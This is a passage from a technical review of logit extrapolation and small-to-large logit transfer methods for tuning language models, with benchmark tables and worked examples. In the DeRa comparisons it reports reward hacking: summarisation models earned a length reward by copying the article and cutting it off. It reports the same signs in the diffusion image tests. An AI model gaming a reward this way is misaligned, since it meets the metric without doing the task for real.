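At λ = 2, each token's weight is its tuned probability squared, divided by its starting probability. "Sorry" has a weight of 0.5²/0.3 = 0.83, and the other two tokens have weights of 0.32 and 0.05. Dividing each weight by the total, 1.20, gives the probabilities in the table. "Sorry" has even odds after tuning, but is strongly preferred at λ = 2 and nearly certain at λ = 5.

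Tuning might also happen to raise the probability of a stray token, such as a fragment of computer code, from 0.00001 to 0.001. Its ratio is 100, so its weight grows 100-fold each time λ goes up by 1, while the weight of "Sorry" grows 1.67-fold. The stray token's probability is still below 1 per cent at λ = 1.5, but it reaches about 8 per cent at λ = 2 and about 86 per cent at λ = 3.

The arithmetic is correct if the ratio measures something the trainers rewarded, but that assumption is weak for rare tokens. Berdoz and colleagues point out that DPO uses fairly small datasets, so the ratio may be badly fitted for tokens that rarely occur in them. They borrow the cut-off from contrastive decoding and apply it to the tuned model's probabilities. In the example, a cut-off of 0.05 removes the stray token and keeps "Well".

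### Comparisons with retrained models

DeRa is meant to imitate retraining, so Liu and colleagues tested it against retrained models. They began with a simple reward of 0 for a summary between 40 and 50 tokens long and −1 for any other length. They fine-tuned T5-small, a small language model, to summarise news articles, then trained it on this reward with reinforcement learning at β = 0.1. They also trained separate models at other values of β and compared each with DeRa at the matching λ. The average reward rose with λ in much the same way for DeRa and the retrained models, and their summaries had similar distributions of length.

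DeRa also reproduced the reward hacking that comes with a weaker penalty. A model can earn the length reward by copying the article and cutting it off at the right length, and summary quality fell as this reward rose, both in the retrained models and under DeRa.

The second test used Reddit posts and a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries. Liu and colleagues again trained at β = 0.1, but with the larger T5-Large, and applied DeRa at six values of λ from 0.5 to 10. The three extrapolated values, 2, 5 and 10, correspond to β values of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The team also trained a model from the SFT checkpoint at each of these β values. Another language model, Google's PaLM 2, chose the better of two summaries, shown in shuffled order, for each of 1,000 test posts.

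By this measure, DeRa and the retrained models agreed well, even above λ = 1. Both beat the original tuned model at some weaker penalties, so the original β had been too high. Liu and colleagues plot the win rates but don't quantify the agreement. No humans judged these summaries, although the reward was based on human preferences.

DeRa matched the retrained models less well on a second measure, which is how often a model gives a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred. Their scores were close at small λ but diverged as λ grew, and Liu and colleagues conclude that DeRa stops being a good approximation in the extrapolated range. This is compatible with the win-rate result, because two models can win equally often while assigning quite different probabilities. The win rate is more useful for choosing a β, but the theory is about probabilities, and the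 evidence for it is weaker above λ = 1.

They repeated the summarisation test with DPO instead of reinforcement learning, again at β = 0.1. The best λ was below 1, which means the penalty had been too weak. The same nominal β was too strong for reinforcement learning and too weak for DPO, which is a good reason to measure the best λ rather than assume it is above 1.

Zephyr-7b, the open chat model also used in the ExPO experiments, had little to gain from extrapolation. Liu and colleagues tried λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2, and the MT-Bench score was already near its peak at λ = 1. It was nearly as high at λ = 0.5, so they retrained the model at the matching β of 0.2, hoping to recover some of the mathematical ability lost in alignment. GSM8K accuracy was 36.5 per cent for the SFT model, 12.7 per cent for the original tuned model and 30.0 per cent for the retrained one. The MT-Bench average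 fell only from 7.37 to 7.23. The most practical use of DeRa may be to find a promising penalty without retraining for each candidate, then train once more to produce an ordinary model.

The most precise comparison comes from image generation. In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) adapted DeRa to diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture over many steps. They aligned the image model SDXL at six values of β and used each aligned model to imitate the others. For the 15 pairs with λ between 0 and 1, PickScore (a learned measure of which pictures people prefer) differed from the retrained model's by 0.00036 on average, about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation of 0.0014. The imitation still worked for λ moderately above 1, but at higher values the pictures degraded and showed signs of reward hacking.

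Part of that trouble may be specific to diffusion. Each diffusion step combines two normal distributions, and when their variances differ, a large λ can make the combined variance negative. A language model has no such limit because softmax returns valid probabilities for any λ. Its text can still become incoherent, as DeRa's does at high λ.

### Better scores above λ = 1

Other groups have used the formula to get better answers, without comparing its results with those of retraining. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* reports that, at λ = 2, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for models with full DPO training rose from 20.2 to 28.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 25.2 to 36.5 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B. Their scores on Arena-Hard, a set of harder user requests, rose by 10 and 12.5 points respectively.

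The same table seems to contain a copying error in the AlpacaEval results for the two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Both show large drops, but their entries are identical to the second decimal place in both the length-controlled and the raw win rate. On Arena-Hard, one of the two models gained about 8 points and the other lost about 6. These results are too weak to support much of a conclusion about small models.

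Berdoz and colleagues provide a broader test through one of their baselines, which adds a multiple of the logit difference to the SFT model's logits. This is DeRa, apparently at λ = 4. They tried it on four models and six preference datasets, and in all 24 combinations a reward model scored its answers above those of the DPO model. The DPO models were trained on only a tenth of the preference data, so they probably had much room to improve, like the briefly trained models that ExPO improved most.

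With a 3B Llama model, the reward model scored this baseline much higher on average than the plain DPO model (10.0 versus 8.5), but human ratings showed no visible gain. In a study with 40 raters, the baseline's Elo rating (computed from wins and losses, as in chess) was 1513, slightly below the DPO model's 1524. That gap is too small to show that extrapolation made the answers worse.

Berdoz and colleagues propose a method that applies the cut-off for rare tokens, then picks the remaining token with the highest ratio of tuned to starting probability. This selection rule is the limit of DeRa as λ grows without bound. Human raters preferred the method's answers to the plain DPO model's in 58.7 per cent of comparisons. The most extreme version did best with raters, which suggests that rare tokens cause much of the damage at high λ, although the method also differs from DeRa in other ways. Results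 were mixed for models trained by PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

### The cost of a second model

DeRa saves training but doubles the memory and decoding time, because both models must run for every token. Berdoz and colleagues measured the slowdown for their own two-model method, which generated text at about half the normal speed on one GPU and about three quarters on two GPUs working in parallel. This hardly matters for an experiment, but it would be noticeable to a company serving millions of users. Mixing the two models' weights instead avoids the extra memory and decoding time but loses some quality.

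Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, get both sets of logits from one model. They copy the network's first layer and insert the copy in front of the original. They set the copy's output matrices to zero so that it passes its input through unchanged, and the enlarged model at first behaves exactly like the SFT model. They then train only the new layer with DPO, which is about 2 per cent of the parameters for Llama 3.1 8B.

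To generate text, the model processes the input twice, once with the new layer and once without it. Both results go through the remaining layers, and the program combines the two sets of logits with a coefficient λ, as in DeRa. A user can change λ at any time, much like the temperature setting.

The model stores one set of weights instead of two, but it still performs two passes and needs twice the key-value cache, the memory that holds intermediate results for earlier text. Merging the two streams in an early layer would avoid most of the extra computation and memory, but according to *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, it often makes the model repeat exclamation marks.

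Zhu and colleagues tested four models, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The figures are win rates in per cent, length-controlled for AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 | Arena-Hard, λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 17.3 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 22.0 | 20.9 | 24.4 | 29.8 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.1 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 16.3 | 15.3 |
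| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.7 | 30.7 | 31.0 | 45.1 | 50.8 | 50.3 |

At λ = 1, the single added layer does about as well as full DPO training. Raising λ above 1 improves three of the four models on AlpacaEval, with most of the gain reached by λ = 1.5. The gains are larger on Arena-Hard, particularly for the two Llama models, but its scores are not corrected for length, so longer answers may account for some of the difference.

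As λ rose from 1 to 2, Qwen2.5 7B's score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, fell from 72.7 to 65.5 per cent. It had scored 82.2 per cent before alignment. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 60.7 to 54.7 per cent, although alignment had improved its maths. Both models gained on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

Qwen2.5 7B's second-turn score on MT-Bench fell from 7.01 before alignment to 6.70 at λ = 1 and 5.58 at λ = 2, even as its first-turn score rose. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the preference data, which contains only single-turn exchanges, and a second epoch of SFT on longer conversations did make the drop smaller. But the data can't be the whole explanation, because full DPO on the same dataset raised the second-turn score to 7.80, and DeRa at λ = 2 raised it further, to 8.28. The drop seems to come at least partly from confining all of the alignment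 to one layer.

Changing λ during a conversation can avoid the problem. With λ = 2 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second, the second-turn score was 7.71, compared with 5.58 when λ stayed at 2. Weight extrapolation doesn't allow this, because λ is fixed when the weights are computed.

The same architecture allows extrapolation in the opposite direction. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* trained the added layer of a 7B reasoning model on short solutions, so that raising λ shortened its reasoning. Setting λ below 0 made its reasoning longer than the original model's, and accuracy improved by nearly 4 per cent on average across three maths benchmarks.

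### Training a model to match the extrapolated logits

Training a single model to produce the extrapolated probabilities removes the need for the second pass. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token distribution, and here the teacher is the DeRa combination of two models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* applies this to a 1.5B reasoning model and a version of it that others had trained with reinforcement learning for 3,800 GPU hours. The student begins as the starting model and trains for only 200 steps. In the table, AIME is a competition with 30 problems a year, and the last column shows how much shorter the answers became.

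| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.0 | 19.6 | 80.2 | – |
| Tuned model | 37.5 | 30.4 | 85.2 | 33.9 |
| Student, λ = 1.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 85.2 | 37.5 |
| Student, λ = 2 | 37.5 | 28.3 | 85.0 | 42.1 |
| Student, λ = 5 | 31.3 | 27.5 | 84.0 | 47.8 |
| Student, λ = 10 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 81.6 | 50.8 |

The gain at λ = 1.5 on AIME 2024 is about nine more correct answers out of 240, and scores on the other two tests barely changed, so the gain may be luck. The trend in answer length is much clearer. Reinforcement learning had made the model more accurate and more concise, and extrapolation kept shortening the answers as λ increased well past the point where accuracy stopped improving.

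In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a more convincing gain with a similar method, in which the student trains on text it writes itself. They trained a 4B Qwen3 model on maths with reinforcement learning, then taught the original model to match the combination of the two. Average accuracy on four competition tests was 46.0 per cent for the tuned model, 46.5 for a student trained at λ = 1 and 48.0 at λ = 1.25. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the tuned model only to 46.9 per cent. Code generation also improved at λ = 1.25, by about one point over the tuned model.

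This training can in theory reach the exact whole-response optimum that DeRa misses, because a student can learn which openings lead to good endings. But Yang and colleagues simplify training in the usual way, by crediting each token only with its own log ratio, and this brings back the token-by-token approximation.

The useful range of λ was narrow. At λ = 1.5 training could become unstable and accuracy could fall, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the student optimizing for tokens with excessively large log ratios. This is the same stray-token problem, except that training now builds it into the weights. *REOPD* (2026) criticizes using one λ for every token on the same grounds, and adds that each new training setting needs its own search for λ. *$D^2$-OPD* (2026) points to a reason for this, which is that the target's distance beyond the teacher depends on the size of the log ratios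 as well as on λ. A λ of 1.25 can therefore be a small step for one pair of models and a large one for another.

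## Carrying a small model's logit difference to a larger model

DeRa applies a logit difference to the model it came from. Applying it to a larger model with the same vocabulary lets developers tune a small model cheaply and carry the change to a large one that they can't afford to tune, or whose weights they don't have. The formula is:

z = z_L + λ(z₁ − z₀)

Here z_L are the logits of the large base model, z₁ are those of the small tuned model, and z₀ are those of the small base model. All three models take the same text as input at each step.

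### One sum with two interpretations

Mitchell and colleagues derive emulated fine-tuning by asking which model would maximise the small pair's implicit reward while staying close to the large base model. The exact solution of the RLHF objective gives:

π(y|x) ∝ π_L(y|x) · π₁(y|x)/π₀(y|x)

"An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models" uses the term "up-scaling" for adding the logit difference between two small models, which serves as the reward, to a larger base model. Like DeRa, the method applies its formula one token at a time.

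Proxy-tuning starts from the toxicity experiments in *DExperts* instead. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) add the logits of a small tuned model (the expert) to the larger model's logits and subtract those of the small base model (the anti-expert). Taking logs of Mitchell and colleagues' formula for a single token gives the same sum at λ = 1.

This example is based on one from Mitchell and colleagues, but its numbers are invented. A user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and the answer is Paris. The small base model often continues with his year of birth. Tuning makes it name a place, but it still gives Paris and an incorrect city the same probability.

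| Answer | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio | Large base | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Beijing | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The small pair's logit difference favors a place over a year, and the large model's own logits favor Paris over Beijing. Doubling the difference brings the year's probability close to zero but leaves the odds of Paris against Beijing at 8 to 1, because tuning the small model shifted both cities' logits equally.

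Transfer and amplification are separate steps, and either can fail while the other works. Most transfer experiments keep λ at 1, so their success is not evidence that a larger λ would work.

### Early tests with Llama, Vicuna and Falcon

Mitchell and colleagues tested up-scaling on three families of open models from 2023. They used the logit difference between 7B base and chat models to steer base models of 65B (Llama-1, with Vicuna as its chat version), 70B (Llama-2) and 180B (Falcon). The prompts were 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 checked the answers for factual errors and estimated how likely they were to satisfy a critical user.

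On average, up-scaling gave nearly 70 per cent of the factuality improvement gained by replacing the small chat model with the large one, but it improved helpfulness less. Mitchell and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding a large model's logit difference to a small base model, which mainly improved helpfulness. They conclude that larger-scale pretraining mostly adds factual knowledge, while larger-scale tuning mostly makes answers more useful.

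GPT-4, which served as the fact-checker, agreed with crowd workers only 61 per cent of the time on whether an answer contained any error. When the team examined 30 of the disagreements, GPT-4 was right in 77 per cent of them, so the human labels were probably less accurate than GPT-4's.

Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on standard benchmarks, using the logit difference between Llama-2 7B and its chat version. The table gives their results for the 70B model. AlpacaFarm is a set of open-ended instructions, and GPT-4 compares the model's answers with those of an older model. GSM tests school maths. ToxiGen measures how often a model continues a list of hateful statements with more hateful statements.

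| Test | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B base with the 7B difference | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate (%) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM, accuracy (%) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic outputs (%) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (%) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative (%) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

On average across the five scores, proxy-tuning closed 88.1 per cent of the gap between the base model and its chat version at 70B, and 91.1 per cent at 13B.

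These percentages make proxy-tuning look better than it is, because the untuned base models score so poorly. By the same calculation, the 7B chat model on its own closes about 76 per cent of the 70B gap and 87 per cent of the 13B gap. Adding the larger base model raises these figures by only about 12 and 4 percentage points. The average also hides a weaker result in maths, where proxy-tuning closed only about half the gap for the 70B model.

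On open-ended TruthfulQA, proxy-tuning beat the 70B chat model, giving true answers 92.3 per cent of the time against 85.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage knowledge that a change made during decoding leaves intact. However, they gave the 7B chat model a system prompt asking for honest answers and did not give it to the base models. The logit difference on this test therefore includes the effects of both the prompt and training.

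An analysis of individual tokens suggests that transfer works as well as it does partly because a large base model needs much the same changes in style as a small one and can supply the facts itself. On AlpacaFarm, proxy-tuning changed the 13B model's most likely token at only 17 per cent of positions, mostly near the start of the answer. The words it promoted most on TruthfulQA came in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide". In maths solutions, it affected the left-hand side of equations, where the model sets up a calculation, more than the right, where it gives the result.

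Up-scaling runs three models, but two of them are small, so a simple implementation with a 70B model was only about 1.5 times slower than the 70B chat model alone. Mitchell and colleagues then made up-scaling nearly 2.5 times faster, without changing its output, by using speculative decoding, in which the small chat model proposes several tokens at once and the other models check them together. On the Reddit questions, this produced 15.1 tokens a second, compared with 9.3 for ordinary decoding from the 70B chat model.

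### Raising λ on TruthfulQA

The main proxy-tuning experiments use no adjustable coefficient. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues varied a coefficient λ from 0.2 to 2.0 and scored TruthfulQA answers separately for truthfulness and informativeness. Truthfulness rose throughout this range, including above λ = 1, but informativeness peaked at λ = 0.4 and then declined.

They suspect that a little of the chat model's tuning helps the base model address the question, while more makes it decline to answer. This test counts a refusal as truthful but not informative, so some of the gain in truthfulness above λ = 1 may come from the model answering fewer questions. Users can adjust λ to balance truthfulness against informativeness, but the experiment doesn't show that λ = 2 gives better answers overall.

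Mitchell and colleagues also adjusted coefficients but did not extrapolate. They tuned one 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then added a mixture of the two logit differences, with coefficients that summed to one. Changing the coefficients moved the model smoothly between the two goals. Adding the mixture to a 70B base model improved the whole trade-off, giving more helpfulness at the same rate of harmful answers.

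### Long reasoning from a small model

Changing a chat model's style mostly affects a few early tokens. Long reasoning is a harder case, because the model has to keep checking and correcting its work over thousands of tokens. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the same sum can transfer long reasoning. Its method, ThinkLogit, steers Qwen2.5-32B, which doesn't normally reason at length, with the logit difference between a 1.5B maths model and a version of that model trained on long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average accuracy over eight attempts at each problem, with λ = 1.

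| Test | 32B alone (%) | 1.5B reasoning model (%) | 32B with the 1.5B difference (%) | 32B trained to reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 75.4 |

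The combination beat both of its component models on all six tests, although it beat the small model on AIME 2025 by only about one answer in 240. It closed 30 per cent of the gap to a 32B model trained directly on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which is a useful gain given that the large model needed no training.

On AIME 2024, the 1.5B logit difference raised the 32B model's accuracy by 7.9 points, and the difference from a larger guide, a 7B reasoning model, raised it by 21.2 points, to 35.8 per cent. The comparison omits the 7B reasoning model's own score, which a user would need to decide whether to run the 32B model at all. If the 7B model alone scores above 35.8 per cent, adding the 32B model lowers accuracy.

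The difference can also come from reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR is a 1.5B reasoning model trained further with RLVR. Adding the change in logits from that training to the 32B reasoning model raised its score from 45.8 to 47.5 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 35.0 to 37.9 per cent on AIME 2025. These gains are about four and seven more correct answers out of 240 on each test, so they could easily be noise. If they are real, they are a good example of transfer, because DeepScaleR itself scored only 30.0 and 23.8 per cent.

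In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied λ, with the results below for the 1.5B difference.

| λ | AIME 2025 (%) | Average tokens | AMC 2023 (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 1,103 | 57.2 | 835 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 4,282 | 36.6 | 2,399 |
| 1 | 19.2 | 5,977 | 62.2 | 4,343 |
| 1.5 | 13.3 | 4,875 | 41.9 | 3,381 |

Extrapolation clearly hurt here. At λ = 1.5, the AMC score was 20 points lower than at λ = 1 and well below that of the untouched 32B model. Adding only half the difference (λ = 0.5) gave an even lower score. The answers at this setting were three to four times as long as the untouched model's and less accurate, so the model seems to have picked up the length of long reasoning without its benefits. The later version of the paper repeated the AMC test with λ = 0.75 and 1.25 added, and λ = 1 again scored highest.

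These results are quite unlike the smooth trade-off on TruthfulQA. They also go against the assumption behind weight-space extrapolation that quality rises steadily between the two endpoints. With a transferred difference, the score at a small λ may be a poor predictor of the score at a larger one.

Adding the difference from the first token often produced repetitive text, so the earlier version added it only after the 32B model had generated 100 tokens. Without this delay, the AMC score fell from 62.2 to 50.9 per cent.

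### Rare tokens and truncation

Stray tokens cause trouble in DeRa only when λ goes above 1. At λ = 1, the starting model's probability cancels out, and any error in it disappears:

p₀(v) · p₁(v)/p₀(v) = p₁(v)

With a large base model, nothing cancels. The result is p_L(v) · p₁(v)/p₀(v), which can also be written as the small tuned model's probability multiplied by a correction for size:

p₁(v) · [p_L(v)/p₀(v)]

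Errors in p₀ now matter at any λ above 0. Suppose the small base model gives an odd token a probability of 10⁻⁸, the small tuned model gives it 10⁻⁵ and the large base model gives it 10⁻⁴. No model would produce this token in practice. But the large base model's probability is 10,000 times the small base model's, so the token's weight in the sum is 10⁻⁵ × 10,000 = 0.1. A sensible token that all three models give a probability of 10 per cent has the same weight. Training does little to make a model distinguish 10⁻⁸ from 10⁻⁶, but the difference changes the token's weight 100-fold.

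Mitchell and colleagues tried limiting the correction to plausible tokens. At each step, they found the smallest set of tokens whose total probability under the small tuned model exceeded a threshold. They applied the large-to-small ratio to tokens in the set and used a ratio of 1 for all the others. An implausible token therefore keeps the low probability that the small tuned model gave it. The results for Llama-2 were:

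| Threshold | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

Only the loosest threshold reduced errors, and the reduction would be about three errors over 256 prompts. The tighter thresholds increased errors by about a sixth. This is probably because the correct fact is sometimes a token to which the small model assigns low probability, and the large model's correction is most useful in those cases. Truncation treats these tokens the same as badly modelled ones.

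The choice of model for the cut-off also matters. Liu and colleagues tuned a 7B model on school maths problems, and it learned from the training data to put four hash signs before the final answer. When they used this model to proxy-tune 13B and 70B models, at least 99.7 per cent of the larger models' answers followed the format, which only the small tuned model had learned. A cut-off based on the large base model's probabilities could have removed the hash signs, while one based on the small tuned model's probabilities would keep them.

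These experiments all used λ = 1. Larger values would add DeRa's problem with stray tokens to the mismatch between the two model sizes.

### Fewer models and different vocabularies

Up-scaling needs two small models at every step because neither one contains the difference by itself. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Reward Tuning*, train a single network to output the difference directly. This reward network starts as a copy of the base model and outputs a number r(v) for every token. During training, its output is added to the frozen base model's log-probabilities:

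p(v) ∝ p_base(v) · exp(r(v))

Training adjusts only the reward network, so that this combined distribution predicts the correct tokens. At inference, the user can replace the base model with a newer or larger one that has the same vocabulary. This requires one extra model instead of two. In tests on images and text, Chijiwa and colleagues found that the method was about as accurate as emulated fine-tuning and used less time and memory.

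They also prove a bound on how much the combined model can change when someone swaps the base. If the KL divergence between the old and new base models is at most ε, the divergence between the two combined models is at most proportional to √ε. The proof assumes a limit on how far the largest value of exp(r) can exceed the average value. A rare token with a huge reward breaks this assumption. A large λ may also break it, because multiplying r by λ widens the gap between the largest value and the average. The bound is most useful for a small update to a base model. A model ten times larger might differ too much from the original for the bound to be useful.

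Requiring a shared vocabulary is more restrictive, because developers often build a new one for each family of models. Zhang and colleagues avoided this requirement by matching each token in one vocabulary to the token with the most similar spelling in the other. The reasoning logit difference they took from Qwen models then improved models from three other families on MATH-500, by up to 25.9 points. The matches are approximate, and some tokens have no close counterpart.

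*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the problem of mismatched vocabularies by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the units in which computers store text. Any two models then share a vocabulary of 256 possible bytes, so proxy-tuning can add and subtract their log-probabilities as before.

The conversion must account for the different ways a model can split the same text into tokens. Suppose the text so far is "Hello wor". If it is split into "Hello" and " wor", the model OLMo2-1B gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005, because its training data always contained " world" as one token. To correctly calculate the probability that the next byte is "l", Hayase and colleagues list every valid sequence of tokens that covers the text so far, including those whose last token runs past its end. They add up the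 probabilities of the sequences that continue with "l" and divide by the total for all the sequences.

The list stays short because only the last few bytes are ever ambiguous. On average, the method processed only 0.72 more tokens than ordinary decoding, but it does this extra work at every byte, and most tokens contain several bytes. It works with byte-pair encoding, which most current models use to build their vocabularies. In transfer, the sum now has a separate normalising constant for each byte, so the result can differ from the token-level version even when all the models share a vocabulary.

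Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, a closed model whose interface gave the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens. They restricted the test to multiple-choice questions about recent news, where only the letters A to D matter, and trained a 7B Llama on news articles retrieved for those questions. Training raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4 to 37.2 per cent, and adding its logit difference to GPT-3.5 raised the larger model's accuracy from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent. The gain was small but statistically significant, even though the small model was much worse at the test than GPT-3.5.

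### Training the difference into the large model

Weak-to-strong preference optimisation (WSPO) removes the small models from inference entirely. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, train the large model to change its probabilities in proportion to the changes in a small one. For a response y of length |y|, the loss is:

(1/|y|) · [γ · log(π_θ(y|x)/π_L(y|x)) − log(π₁(y|x)/π₀(y|x))]²

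Here π_θ is the large model in training and π_L is the same model before training. The loss is zero when:

log(π_θ(y|x)/π_L(y|x)) = (1/γ) · log(π₁(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

So λ = 1/γ. With γ = 1, the large model learns to copy the small model's change at its original size, and with γ = 0.1 it learns a change ten times as large.

The large model can't fully meet the second target. Suppose some responses together held half of the starting probability and the small model made each of them 1.5 times as likely. At λ = 10, each would have to become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely, but their total probability can at most double. The exact solution of the RLHF objective avoids this with its normalising constant, but WSPO omits the constant and assumes it stays close to 1. Training with γ = 0.1 therefore has a weaker effect than a true λ of 10, by an amount that depends on the data.

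Zhu and colleagues used this setting to tune Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They tuned the 1.5B model with DPO on UltraFeedback, then used the resulting change to train the 7B model. The judge was GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B before tuning | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 1.5B after DPO | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| 7B before tuning | 39.7 | 30.7 |
| 7B after DPO | 39.3 | 32.1 |
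| 7B after WSPO | 49.6 | 47.0 |

A 1.6-point gain on Arena-Hard in the small model became a 9.9-point gain in the large one, which Zhu and colleagues call amplification. Part of the difference comes from measuring gains in percentage points, because the same improvement in the odds of winning adds far fewer points to a model that wins 2 per cent of its comparisons than to one that wins about 40 per cent. Measured by those odds, the larger model improved by about as much as the smaller one. The small model's odds rose by a factor of 1.7 on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, while the large model's rose by a factor of 1.5 on Arena-Hard and 2.0 on AlpacaEval.

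The more surprising result is that WSPO beat DPO on the same preference data by ten points on Arena-Hard. The low value of γ probably explains part of this, and Zhu and colleagues ran a useful control that separates strength from transfer. They took an SFT version of the 7B model and the DPO model trained from it, and used WSPO to apply the 7B model's own difference to the SFT version. In this comparison, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the Arena-Hard scores were:

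| 7B model | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT | 4.7 |
| DPO | 11.2 |
| WSPO with the 7B difference, γ = 1 | 10.9 |
| WSPO with the 7B difference, γ = 0.5 | 14.9 |
| WSPO with the 7B difference, γ = 0.1 | 15.3 |
| WSPO with the 1.5B difference, γ = 0.1 | 27.7 |

At γ = 1, the method reproduced the DPO model's score, as expected. Doubling the difference raised the score by four points, so extrapolation helped even without a change in model size. Going from a nominal λ of 2 to 10 added almost nothing.

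At the same γ, the small model's difference did much better than the large model's own. This is hard to explain if the small model is only a stand-in for the large one. It may have learned a cleaner signal from the preference data because it had less capacity to memorise quirks. Or its probabilities may have moved further during DPO, so the same γ would change the 7B model more. Zhu and colleagues say that they can't explain the amplification. An obvious next step would be to compare the typical size of the log ratios in the two models.

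The small model's own scores don't need to improve. DPO lowered Llama 3.2 1B's Arena-Hard score from 12.6 to 11.2 per cent, but transferring the change to Llama 3.1 8B raised the larger model's score from 48.3 to 57.2 per cent. A small model may move towards better answers without being able to write them. WSPO also helped, though less, when Zhu and colleagues trained on the answers that judges had rejected. This suggests that most of the information is in the difference between the small models rather than in the training text.

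The 7B model still did well on maths and general knowledge. Its GSM8K accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent, and its TruthfulQA score rose from 41 to 47 per cent. Once the small models were ready, training took 54 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with at least 95 hours for reinforcement learning with PPO.

### When the small model's difference is wrong for the large one

Tuning a small model may fix weaknesses that a large model doesn't have, or introduce mistakes that the large model wouldn't make. Suppose the small base model gives a right and a wrong token 50 per cent each, and tuning raises the wrong one to 90 per cent. If the large base model gives the right token 80 per cent, adding the small model's logit difference lowers that to 31 per cent at λ = 1 and about 5 per cent at λ = 2. The large model's original prediction was better, but the method can't give it more weight on this question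 because λ is the same for every question.

Liu and colleagues found a case of poor transfer in programming. Code Llama 7B is Llama-2 7B further trained extensively on code. The table shows how often at least one of ten attempts at a problem passed its tests.

| Model | CodexEval (%) | DS-1000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B code model | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B base with the 7B difference | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 70B base with the 7B difference | 70.7 | 50.6 |
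| 13B code model | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B code model | 89.2 | 67.6 |

In three of the four cases, adding the 7B code model's logit difference to a larger base model worked worse than using the 7B code model alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that general pretraining at a larger scale doesn't help once a model has specialised. Tuning 7B models on trivia questions or school maths transferred much better. With the trivia difference, the 70B model scored 62.7 per cent, close to the 63.1 per cent it scored when tuned directly. These tasks need a particular format plus knowledge or reasoning that the larger base model already has, whereas the code model had learned a lot of new material.

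Transferring all of post-training can also fail. Zhu and colleagues used WSPO to apply the whole difference between Qwen2-1.5B and its instruction-tuned version to the 7B base model, but the 7B model's Arena-Hard score rose only from 7.7 to 9.3 per cent. They attribute the small gain to the lack of high-quality knowledge that a model gains in SFT, which a small model's difference doesn't supply. Proxy-tuning did far better with a similar difference in Llama-2, but the tests were easier and the 7B chat model already scored well on them.

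There is also a theoretical reason to expect errors. Berdoz and colleagues showed that a token's log ratio partly reflects the value of what can follow it, and that this value depends on which model writes the rest. A small model might learn to avoid a short proof because it usually gets the last step wrong. The ratio would then steer a large model away from a proof it could have finished.

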